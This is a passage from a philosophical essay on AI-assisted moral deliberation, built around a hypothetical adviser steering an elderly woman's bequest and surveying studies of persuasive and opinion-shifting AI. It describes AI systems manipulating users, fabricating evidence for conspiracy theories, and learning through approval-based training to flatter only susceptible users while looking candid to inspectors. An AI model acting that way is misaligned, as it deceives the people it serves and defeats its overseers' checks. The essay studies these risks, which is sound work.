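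Carlsmith also objects that the approach is too passive, because it encourages a person to treat her values as something an imaginary better self has already settled, leaving her only to find out what that self thinks. But the better self would have to decide too, and she could not do so by asking what a fully informed person would choose, since she is one. He concludes that a person does best to regard idealised selves as advisers, whom she may follow or ignore, and that she partly creates her values by choosing among them.

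Reflection may still be useful despite these problems. Carlsmith grants that many procedures may agree, or agree about enough. He also warns against making too much of vagueness, since there really are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald. Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends partly on who gets to resolve it.

### When an interested party picks the verdict

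According to premise 1 of the argument against the test, a verdict has no authority if it depends on an unvetted choice of route, whether that choice is arbitrary or serves someone's interests. A defender of the constitutive reading can reject this claim about arbitrary choices. Perhaps Ruth's values leave the question open, so that a large bequest and a small one would both be faithful to them. Then choosing her conversation by chance does no harm, just as tossing a coin between two equally attractive holidays does none. That seems right, so premise 1 is too strong as it stands.

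The case is different when the person choosing has a stake in the choice. Suppose an executor selling a house receives two offers that are equally good for the heirs, and accepts the one from his cousin. The heirs still have grounds for complaint, because they have only his word that the offers were equal, and he had a motive for thinking so. Also, if the offers really were equal, the heirs could have made the choice themselves.

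Both complaints apply to Ruth's adviser. Ruth doesn't know that her values left the matter open, and she believes the arguments settled it. If she had known that an equally good conversation would have ended with "not much", she might have split the estate, asked her grandson what he thought, or gone back to her first answer because it was at least her own. The adviser made a question with two acceptable answers appear to have only one, and that answer favoured the adviser.

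The effect is easier to see across many people. Among the thousand Ruths, the biased adviser produced 250 more large bequests than the random one. If each is worth £400,000, the bias has redirected £100 million, although the test counts none of the thousand verdicts as wrong.

One reply to Carlsmith's essay recommends proceeding by small steps. A person first fixes whatever most obviously prevents her from thinking well, such as exhaustion or a threat, and her slightly improved self then chooses the next improvement. She therefore never has to defer to a stranger. The reply concedes that the method becomes less useful once the obvious problems are gone, because choosing the next step is itself a hard question of value. A guide can exploit this difficulty by steering her towards the end point it prefers while she approves every step. A process with ten steps, and two equally acceptable ways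 to take each, offers 1,024 paths to choose from.

Such a guide can't change verdicts that are the same on every route. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, however much they disagreed about everything else. If all twelve of Ruth's routes lead her to leave something to her grandson, no adviser who kept to the rules could have talked her out of it, and that part of her verdict needs no vetting. So premise 1, restricted to interested choices, matters only for questions on which the routes lead to different verdicts. But Ruth has taken only one route, so she can't tell which parts of her verdict she would also have reached by the others.

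### Setting the questions and drafting the text

An AI system that assists a deliberation usually does more than answer questions. It may decide what to ask, suggest wording for a person's view, and summarise what other people think. In each of these jobs, it partly determines how the deliberation proceeds. The most direct experimental evidence on this concerns drafting.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to argue one side. All participants then answered a survey on the topic, and 500 other people judged which opinions the posts expressed. The assistant shifted both the posts and the survey answers. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people who used the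 assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They did it partly because Gmail, Google Docs and social media sites already offer to complete people's sentences, as Williams-Ceci explains in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The Brazilian news agency Folhapress reports in *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026) that the 2,582 participants wrote about political and social questions, some with suggestions from ChatGPT and some without. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to favour one side, and it did so even when the participant had begun by arguing for the other.

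In one experiment, the assistant's suggestions favoured standardised tests in education, and only 30.8% of the people who saw them rejected them. In another, the suggestions opposed the death penalty and letting convicted criminals vote, but supported genetically modified crops and fracking, a mixture that doesn't belong to any one political camp. In that experiment, 35.3% rejected them. The researchers also compared each person's opinions before and after writing in the second experiment, and found that opinions had moved towards the assistant's. Folhapress reports that most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

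Participants also tended not to notice that their opinions had changed. The researchers tried warning people about the bias before and after the task. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Unlike the judge in the prosecutor example, the participants couldn't allow for the bias exactly, because people can't tell from a general warning that an assistant may be biased which of its suggestions to discount, or by how much.

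*Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, suggests why people might fail to notice. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Those ideas often appeared while participants were working out what to say, and affected what seemed natural to write next. The paper compares this with research on how news organisations influence which issues the public considers important. The study isn't strictly causal, so the explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test. If it is correct, Ruth could examine every argument honestly, reject all those she found unconvincing, and still reach the conclusion the adviser was heading towards.

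These experiments support premise 2 only indirectly. A suggested sentence often contains an argument that the writer hadn't thought of, so the groups differed in what they had considered as well as in the order in which they considered it. In the notation, *E* changed along with *r*. A defender of the test can say that the groups would have reached the same views if everyone had seen every argument, and the results don't rule that out. The results do undermine the assumption that a person is safe as long as she accepts only what she agrees with.

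### Assistants that nobody told to take sides

The researchers in those experiments made their assistants biased on purpose. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied models that were not instructed to be biased. They took essays that people had written in 2021, before language models were widely used, and asked models to revise them using feedback from human experts. Even when asked only for grammar corrections, the models changed the meaning significantly. Their changes were large and mostly went in the same direction, while people revising the same essays made smaller changes in various directions. In a separate experiment with live writers, heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the assigned question.

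Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found something like the opposite. They had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and showed the results to 11,091 readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted. Readers thought the writers more opinionated when AI had helped them. The tasks differed, so the two findings needn't conflict, but together they make it hard to predict which way an assistant will push. The writers objected to many of the changes, yet preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning of them. When Röttger and colleagues trained models to reduce the changes that people objected to, users accepted the text less often.

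There is some evidence that models from different companies lean the same way on particular issues. Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes a 2026 study by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues, who asked models from several companies to turn people's writing into better social media posts. Even when told to preserve the meaning, the models shifted the positions expressed. The shifts tended to be in similar directions, towards gun control, legal marijuana and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty. In simulations based on real social networks, small shifts like these accumulated and gradually moved opinion across the network.

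The same team recreated a feature of the social network X in which the Grok model explains a post to readers. The recreated feature was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Premise 3 includes the claim that an AI system's choices may all lean the same way. The revised essays suggest that this can happen without anyone intending it, and the Grok case shows that one line of an operator's instructions can produce it.

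### The Habermas Machine

An AI system can also mediate between people who are deliberating together. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, they write, proposed that rational people deliberating under idealised conditions will reach agreement. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation* explains how the machine works and criticises it from the perspective of democratic theory.

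Each participant privately writes a short statement of their position on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how much each participant will agree with each draft. The participants then rank the group statements, and the system combines the rankings to choose a winner. Each participant privately writes a response to the winning statement, the system drafts revised versions, and a second ranking determines the final statement. The designers tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and replicated their findings in a virtual citizens' assembly. They reported that its statements were less biased than those of human mediators.

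Palomo Hernández argues that the design favours agreement from the outset. The process has to produce a statement, so it can't end with participants finding that their views are irreconcilable. The participants never argue with one another. They write twice and rank twice, and the system does the rest by combining their preferences, although deliberation is partly meant to form those preferences. He adds that Habermas, writing in 2022, called consensus "unattainable". On this account, Habermas requires people to argue with a willingness to agree, but doesn't require them to reach agreement.

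The questions already reflected choices of this kind. A language model generated them from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke extreme views or offensive remarks. One example asked whether it would be good to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which suggests that these taxes have already gone up a good deal. Palomo Hernández grants that a group could bring its own questions to the machine.

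The rule for combining people's views also matters. A 2022 forerunner of the system chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. Suppose three people would score one statement 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first wins on average, 7 to 6, but the second would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. The designers reported that the two approaches gave similar results in practice. The 2024 version instead imitates an election in which every vote counts equally.

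The seriousness of the criticism depends on the machine's purpose. A committee with a deadline needs a statement that most of its members can accept, and the designers acknowledge that different views may persist afterwards. To serve as an idealised deliberation test, however, the machine would need a way to report that reflection had left people divided. If Ruth, her son and her grandson used it to discuss the will, it might offer them a sentence about honouring both family and future generations, which all three could sign without agreeing on how to divide the money.

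### Predicting a verdict that nobody has reached

The Habermas Machine's model for predicting agreement does a small part of what simulated deliberation would require. It uses a few sentences written by each participant to estimate her response to a statement she hasn't yet read. She then ranks the statements, so the designers can compare the estimates with her actual preferences. Developers can improve any prediction of a person's present answers this way, because the answers arrive soon and in large numbers.

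Predicting what Ruth would think after long reflection is a different task. To learn it from examples, a model would need records of people who had reflected for a long time, each of whom would have followed a particular route. If most of them had reflected in philosophy seminars, the model would learn what people think after such seminars. It would then predict *D*(*p*, *E*, *r*) for Ruth with a seminar-like *r*. The choice of route would be hidden in the training data, and no one would have made it deliberately.

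Accurately predicting people's present answers doesn't show that a model can predict what they would say after reflection. Suppose one model has learned only that people usually stick to their first answer, and another has learned how reflection changes minds. Both correctly predict that Ruth will answer "not much" tomorrow morning. They differ only about what she would say after three weeks or three years of reflection. Nobody can find out which model is correct unless she does that reflecting, and if an AI system helps her, the result depends on the route the system chose.

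Simulation has one advantage over assisted deliberation. A simulated Ruth can start afresh each time, whereas the real Ruth would begin her second conversation having already heard the first. With a good simulator, she could run all twelve routes and learn, for example, that nine ended in the large bequest and three in "not much". She has no other way of learning this, and it would show her which parts of her verdict don't depend on the route.

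Someone would still have to decide what counts as a separate route. If two of the three routes to "not much" each come in ten slightly different wordings, and the simulator counts every wording, the score changes from nine against three to nine against twenty-one. A majority among simulated verdicts therefore means little without a reason for counting the routes one way rather than another, although the counting makes no difference when the verdict is unanimous.

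Even a perfect forecast of how deliberation would change someone's values would not settle whether to trust the change. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The book contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. He knows exactly what he would think after reading it, including that he would regard the change as an insight. Like Villiger's prospective parent, he must still decide whether to trust his present self or the self he would become.

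### Deliberation outside the familiar range

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that even an unbiased adviser might lead a person astray. The argument draws on machine learning, where a program that recognises images may do well on pictures like those it learned from but fail on unfamiliar ones. People can also search deliberately for "adversarial examples", inputs that the program gets badly wrong. Dai sees no reason to expect human value judgments to be free of similar faults. People formed these judgments in a limited range of circumstances, and far outside that range the judgments may be close to random.

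An AI system that is sincerely trying to help could take people there. It might give them new powers faster than their moral ideas can develop, or offer them pleasures that part of them can't resist. It might also do so by trying to find out what they want most, because a search for the options and arguments that win the strongest approval finds people's errors of judgment as well as their real preferences.

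A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could mislead even a good judge. Suppose an adviser can generate 10,000 moral arguments, of which 100 are sound. Ruth accepts half of the sound ones and rejects 98% of the unsound ones. If the adviser tries them all on her and keeps those she accepts, it will keep 50 sound arguments and 198 unsound ones, so about four-fifths of the arguments she accepts will be unsound. Her friends never put her in this position, because they could think of only a few arguments and had usually discarded the silly ones first.

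Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered Dai in the comments on a related post. He agreed that people's quick, intuitive value judgments would probably go badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, but he doubted that explicit reasoning would, because people who reason explicitly can notice that something is odd and slow down. Dai replied that some arguments may be extremely persuasive and still wrong. Shah thought this likely on balance, but he added that explicit reasoning has generalised well to environments far outside the one in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures very close to those they learned from.

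Shah's point is strong for factual reasoning. People whose ancestors never counted beyond a few dozen can calculate a spacecraft's path, and if they get it wrong, the spacecraft misses its target. It is less clear that reasoning about values has a comparable record, because if Ruth is mistaken about what she owes to people in the year 3000, she will not see any such failure. Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right judgments, given enough time and friendly company, but thought that it could be wrong for long periods and that perhaps only a few people would reach those judgments. He added that intuition and reasoning can check each other, though they sometimes err in the same direction.

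Another commenter trusted intuition more, arguing that if a grand theory of society implies that a golden age requires killing a whole class of people, a gut feeling that this is wrong is a safeguard against the theory. Dai answered that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined someone who must decide whether to switch off a computer game after finding that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. It is doubtful that anyone's instincts are a reliable guide to that decision.

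A reader raised a more basic objection with Dai. If a person's values are the standard, it is hard to see how they could be wrong about anything, however strange. This objection is hard to answer on the constitutive reading. Dai had no formal definition, but he pointed out that some values seem less arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood, or can support with a deep philosophical argument, has a better claim to be hers than one produced by a cosmic ray striking her brain. He thought random judgments about alien situations were more like the value produced by the cosmic ray.

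If he is right, then whenever Ruth's question becomes strange enough, a careful adviser doesn't know the answer and can't safely ask her, because explaining the question might take her beyond the range in which her judgments mean anything. If the adviser waits, she may die with her first will still in force.

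## Manipulation and how to tell it from good guidance

An adviser that doesn't wait will have to influence Ruth, but not all influence is objectionable. She might welcome a good question at the right moment and object to an adviser that plays on her fear of being forgotten. The test could allow for this by excluding from the set of admissible routes, *R*, any route in which the adviser manipulates her. If people could recognise manipulation reliably, this would remove the worst routes, and it would matter less that an AI system had chosen among the rest. Researchers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, but applying most of them requires information about an AI system that is hard to get.

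### What one would have to know

In 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition of manipulation that Tarsney later criticised. On their account, an AI system manipulates a person if her response to its message benefits the system and came about because the system bypassed her rational deliberation, induced a faulty mental state, or pressured her with a penalty for not doing as it says. Benefiting the system can mean improving its score on whatever its developers trained it to achieve.

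To apply this definition to Ruth's adviser, we would need to know what its developers rewarded, which they could tell us. We would also have to decide whether the adviser bypassed her deliberation. Apparently it didn't, since she spent three weeks deliberating with its help. The definition works better for an adviser that frightens or hurries her than for one that leaves her reasoning intact but chooses what she reasons about. It is also very broad. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions may count as manipulation.

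Carroll and colleagues identify four ingredients in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They also consider how to detect each in an AI system. An incentive exists if influencing people would improve the system's score in training. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, because a system could develop manipulative behaviour by chance.

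A system has intent, in their sense, if we can understand its behaviour as part of reasoning or planning towards some objective, even if the system has no mind. One possible check is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Suppose Ruth had shrugged at the question about the sick child. If the adviser had then tried other questions until one moved her towards the large bequest, and had done the same with other clients, that would look like planning. The transcript of Ruth's three weeks can't show this, because the first question worked on her.

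To judge harm, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If we compare Ruth with herself on the first evening, every change of mind counts as damage, including any that did her good. If we compare her with a Ruth who never met the adviser, we have to estimate what she would have come to think without it, and decide whether "without it" means with no AI system or with another company's. Carroll and colleagues warn that choices like these conceal value judgments.

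On one view, manipulation probably has to be covert. If a person knows about the influence and accepts it, it is persuasion, and if she knows about it but doesn't accept it, it is coercion. Tarsney disagrees, because advertising and political messages can manipulate people who are fully aware of what is going on.

Exposing manipulation does seem to weaken its effect, at least when the exposure is specific. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI agent that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw on-screen labels that identified the agent's manipulative tactics as they appeared and named the aim they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the agent's objective than those of people who saw no labels. General warnings had not helped people who wrote with a biased assistant, so the detail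 may have made the difference, although the tasks differed. But the researchers knew the hidden objective because they had chosen it. Ruth knows that she is talking to an AI system and that it has to ask its questions in some order, but not that another order might have led her to a different conclusion. The company that built the adviser may not know this either.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on how an AI system persuades people. They call its output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output changes people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to undermine their decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical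 evidence and shame a client about his body in the same session.

We can at least separate the coach's evidence from the shaming, but in Ruth's case the same sentences can fall under both definitions. In the earlier example, she gave half weight to any fact that went against her current leaning. An adviser that opens with the six favourable facts offers her only relevant facts, but it also exploits a cognitive bias. Opening with the six unfavourable facts would exploit it in the other direction. The adviser could warn her about the bias, but it couldn't find an order that avoided it.

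### Tarsney's definition

Tarsney looks only at a statement's effect on the person who receives it, not at how the system works or what methods it uses. The standard of comparison is semi-ideal conditions, in which she has been given all the available information relevant to a question or choice and has had enough time to deliberate, given its difficulty.

A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs about that question "further away from the beliefs that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour in that choice further from the behaviour she would endorse under those conditions. She would endorse a belief or behaviour if, under semi-ideal conditions, she would regard it as rational or otherwise appropriate for her actual circumstances. In the simplest case, a statement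 is manipulative if it tends to make her switch from the option she would otherwise have chosen to one she would regard as worse under those conditions.

Suppose that without the adviser, Ruth would have left most of her estate to her family. If, after seeing everything relevant, she would think the large bequest a worse choice, the adviser manipulated her, even if everything it said was true and nobody meant any harm. If she would think it a better choice, the adviser guided her well, even if its owner was hoping for a share of the money.

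The conditions are much less demanding than the ones philosophers usually imagine. Ruth needs to see only publicly available information. She may draw the wrong conclusions from it, reason badly and have time for no more than an adequate look. Tarsney wants researchers to be able to put people in these conditions, or close to them, and observe what they think.

Tarsney has two reasons for not defining manipulation by the system's beliefs and intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have any, and even if they agreed, it would be hard to establish which ones a given system had. More importantly, the danger depends on the system's effects. A system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever beliefs or intentions it has, if any.

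Tarsney rejects an objective standard, on which a statement is manipulative if it leads people to do what is actually bad, because it would permit paternalism and might even require it. Under that standard, an AI system could hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people reached the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the psychological rewards of giving to charity. To separate benevolent deception from other deception, developers or regulators would have to make controversial judgments about what is rational and what is good. If the owner of Ruth's adviser sincerely believes that everyone owes most of their wealth to the distant future, an objective standard would give him reason to act on that belief. Tarsney's standard depends instead on what Ruth would endorse.

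Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions of deception based on behaviour group simple and fairly harmless cases with the strategic deception that worries safety researchers. Berger proposes to attribute generalised beliefs and desires to machines, meaning any internal states that play the right part in guiding behaviour. Even a thermostat has very simple ones. Under this definition, an AI system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe a false claim, has a belief-like state that the claim is false and a desire-like state that she believe it, and acts as it does because of those states.

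The distinction would help predict what an adviser will do next. If Ruth's friend starts checking the adviser's claims, an adviser that misled Ruth by accident will carry on as before, while one that was pursuing an aim may change its approach. But in either case the adviser may have influenced Ruth's verdict too much, so Tarsney's focus on effects seems right for judging that verdict.

### When the standard moves as well

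Suppose one of Ruth's decisions depends on whether a charity that seals old waste sites will still exist in fifty years. Her credence that it will, meaning the probability she assigns to it, is 0.5. Under semi-ideal conditions it would be 0.7. The adviser describes the charity's endowment, and her credence rises to 0.95. If that is the statement's typical effect, the statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, because her credence was 0.2 away from its semi-ideal value and is now 0.25 away. If her credence had risen only to 0.85, it would have been 0.15 away, and the statement would not have been deceptive.

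The simplest way to measure the distance is subtraction. For the general case, Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises misplaced confidence more heavily. The choice of measure matters for borderline statements. A statement that moved Ruth to 0.88 would pass by subtraction, because the distance would fall from 0.2 to 0.18, but fail by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would rise from about 0.08 to about 0.11.

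All of this assumes that someone knows the figure of 0.7. Tarsney describes how researchers could find such figures by comparing what people believe before they hear from an AI system, what they believe afterwards, and what they endorse in the best achievable approximation to semi-ideal conditions. Doing this for one model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and modified versions of a model are easy to produce. Tarsney therefore proposes giving much of the assessment to other AI systems trained to detect misleading statements and add context to them.

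Suppose an AI system assembles the "semi-ideal" information about the charity. There is too much for Ruth to read, so the system selects and summarises, and its selection leans the same way as the adviser's. After reading what the system gives her, she settles on 0.95, and that becomes the standard. The adviser's original statement then moves her from 0.45 away from the standard to exactly matching it.

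| Standard used | Distance at a credence of 0.5 | Distance at a credence of 0.95 | The adviser's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Deceptive |
| 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.225 | Just passes |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | Passes |

An error of 0.025 in the standard is enough to clear the adviser, because the standard has to reach only 0.725, halfway between Ruth's two credences, rather than 0.95. A corrupted standard also makes honest critics count as deceivers. If the standard is 0.95 and a better-informed friend brings Ruth back from 0.95 to 0.7, the friend has moved her 0.25 away from the standard and so counts as deceiving her.

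This analysis concerns the definition, not anything an AI system is known to have done. Tarsney could correctly reply that a slanted selection isn't all the available information, so Ruth was never in semi-ideal conditions and her true semi-ideal credence is still 0.7. That reply saves the definition. But Tarsney chose feasible conditions so that people could observe the answer, and here they have observed the wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong.

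The reply also depends on the available information staying the same. Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. AI systems now write some of that information, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites evidence that their share of social media posts is growing. If most of the pages about the charity came from AI systems with the same slant, an honest and complete survey of them might well bring Ruth to 0.95. This would still be a correct application of the definition, because the standard itself would have changed.

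There may be no single standard for questions of value. Tarsney's conditions cover information and time but not the order in which information arrives. If nine of Ruth's twelve routes lead to the large bequest, three lead to "not much", and all twelve satisfy both conditions, there is no single choice she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. A remark that moves her towards the large bequest is good guidance by the standard of the nine routes and manipulation by the standard of the other three.

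### The same conversation in both directions

Some factual questions avoid this difficulty, because researchers can check the facts without asking what anyone would endorse. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to theories that are still developing. Results like the one from 2024 allow some optimism, because if true claims have better evidence behind them, a machine that can find all the evidence should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth.

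Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so in most cases it was clear which side was wrong.

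The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed the safeguards. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version had almost the same effect, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. The largest changes, however, were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

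In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, at 11.0 points, but the effect of its arguments in favour fell to 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. In many of these, it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

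When the model did argue for the theory under this rule, its effect was 64% as large as without the rule, even though only about 6% of its claims for conspiracies were plainly false. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Tarsney's definition handles these conversations well, since a claim-by-claim check would find little to object to, but they still moved beliefs in the wrong direction.

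A correction could reverse the model's effect on belief. After the first experiment, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the model had misled them. These people then had a second conversation in which its false claims were rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately, and from people who knew exactly what the model had been told to do.

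The fourth experiment explicitly allowed four of the most advanced models of the time to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories, by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, evidently because its developer had built in a safeguard that the other three lacked. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Participants were also more cautious in public than in private. Hearing the case against a theory made them much less willing to post in support of it, while hearing the case for it made them only slightly more willing, if at all.

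These results suggest that a person can't reliably tell from the conversation itself which way she is being led. Ruth is worse off than the participants in one respect, because a fact-checker can find out whether an aircraft's trail contains mind-altering chemicals but can't look up whether distance in time makes a moral difference.

### How far AI systems surpass expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes in full the four experiments in which the AI systems beat champion debaters. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a partner who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI system about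 something unrelated to politics.

The human debaters voted on which issues to use, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Another experiment used professional canvassers, who had typically had around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

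| Persuaders | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each one, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89%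 of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, the experiment can't show whether people were responding to the quantity of argument or to having too little time to answer it.

The fourth experiment is closer to Ruth's situation because it asked people for money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI system increased donations by about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

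Most of the effect on opinion had worn off when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. A single 15-minute conversation therefore has little lasting effect. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate, and Ruth had three weeks of them. She could also sign her will while the effect was strongest.

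These figures record how far people's views moved, so none of them measures manipulation in Tarsney's sense. A good teacher might move people just as far, and policy questions have no agreed answer to show whether people moved towards or away from what they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI systems which way to push. Ruth's adviser may have had no such instruction, but its training could still have taught it to manipulate her.

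Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. The ratings measure approval, which developers use as a proxy for quality. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without other constraints, a model trained this way probably has an incentive to win approval by any means that work. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because that tone fooled the people who rated them.

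Training could go further than that, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 95 of 100 users rate candid advice 8 out of 10 and flattery 7, while the other five rate flattery 10 and candid advice 4. A model that is always candid averages 7.8, and one that always flatters averages 7.15. A model that recognises the five and flatters only them averages 8.1. Training to maximise the average rating will favour this selective flatterer if it finds one, although none of the developers wanted it. An inspector who reads twenty of its conversations, chosen at random, has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing only candid advice.

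Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated something like this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate susceptible users while behaving well with the others. The experiment shows that such training can have this effect, but because the users were simulated, it does not show how often this happens with real people. Other researchers had already described incentives of this kind formally, using diagrams of cause and effect.

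More recent experiments with real people give some reason to doubt that their ratings would correct the problem. In the debating and canvassing experiments, the proportion of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

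In the first two conspiracy experiments, people rated the model that argued for their theory more favourably than the one that argued against it. They thought it more informative and less adversarial, but no more biased, and found its arguments stronger (4.11 to 3.84 on a five-point scale in the first experiment). A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward it for encouraging people's suspicions. This evidence is only tentative, however, because it conflicts with the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments, which reports slightly higher ratings for the model that argued against the theories.

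The persuasion experiments partly support the stronger claim in premise 3, that a guide's choices of route may all lean the same way. They show that a system with a bias could effectively steer people in that direction and that those people would have trouble noticing, but they don't show that advisers without instructions have such a bias. They provide no evidence for the weaker claim, that a guide can't avoid choosing a route.

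GPT-5.2's refusal shows that a developer can make a model lean one way in every conversation on a subject, and that the lean can be towards the truth. The same kind of control would let a company decide which moral or political positions its model will argue for. Premise 3 is only that the choices may lean, so Ruth would need some way to find out whether the lean is good.

Training on approval makes it more plausible that an adviser would lean one way without being instructed to. But it pushes each person towards whatever she will rate highly, which may not be the same verdict for everyone. With the same adviser, a thousand people exactly like Ruth would all reach the same verdict, but her son might reach the opposite one. Such training also wouldn't obviously favour the large bequest. Ruth began with "not much", and the easiest way to please her on the first evening would have been to agree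 that she had earned her money and could leave it where she liked. If the adviser's training did lead her to the large bequest, that may be because she enjoys being the sort of person who worries about the year 2300, and the adviser had learned to encourage whatever people like to believe about themselves.

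## Whether the deliberator's own endorsement can certify the process

Ruth could answer that she went through the three weeks herself and has no complaint, even if the adviser encouraged what she likes to believe about herself and another opening question would have led her to a different view. If she approves of how she reached her view, it seems presumptuous for anyone else to disapprove on her behalf. Tarsney's definition of manipulation also depends on what she would endorse.

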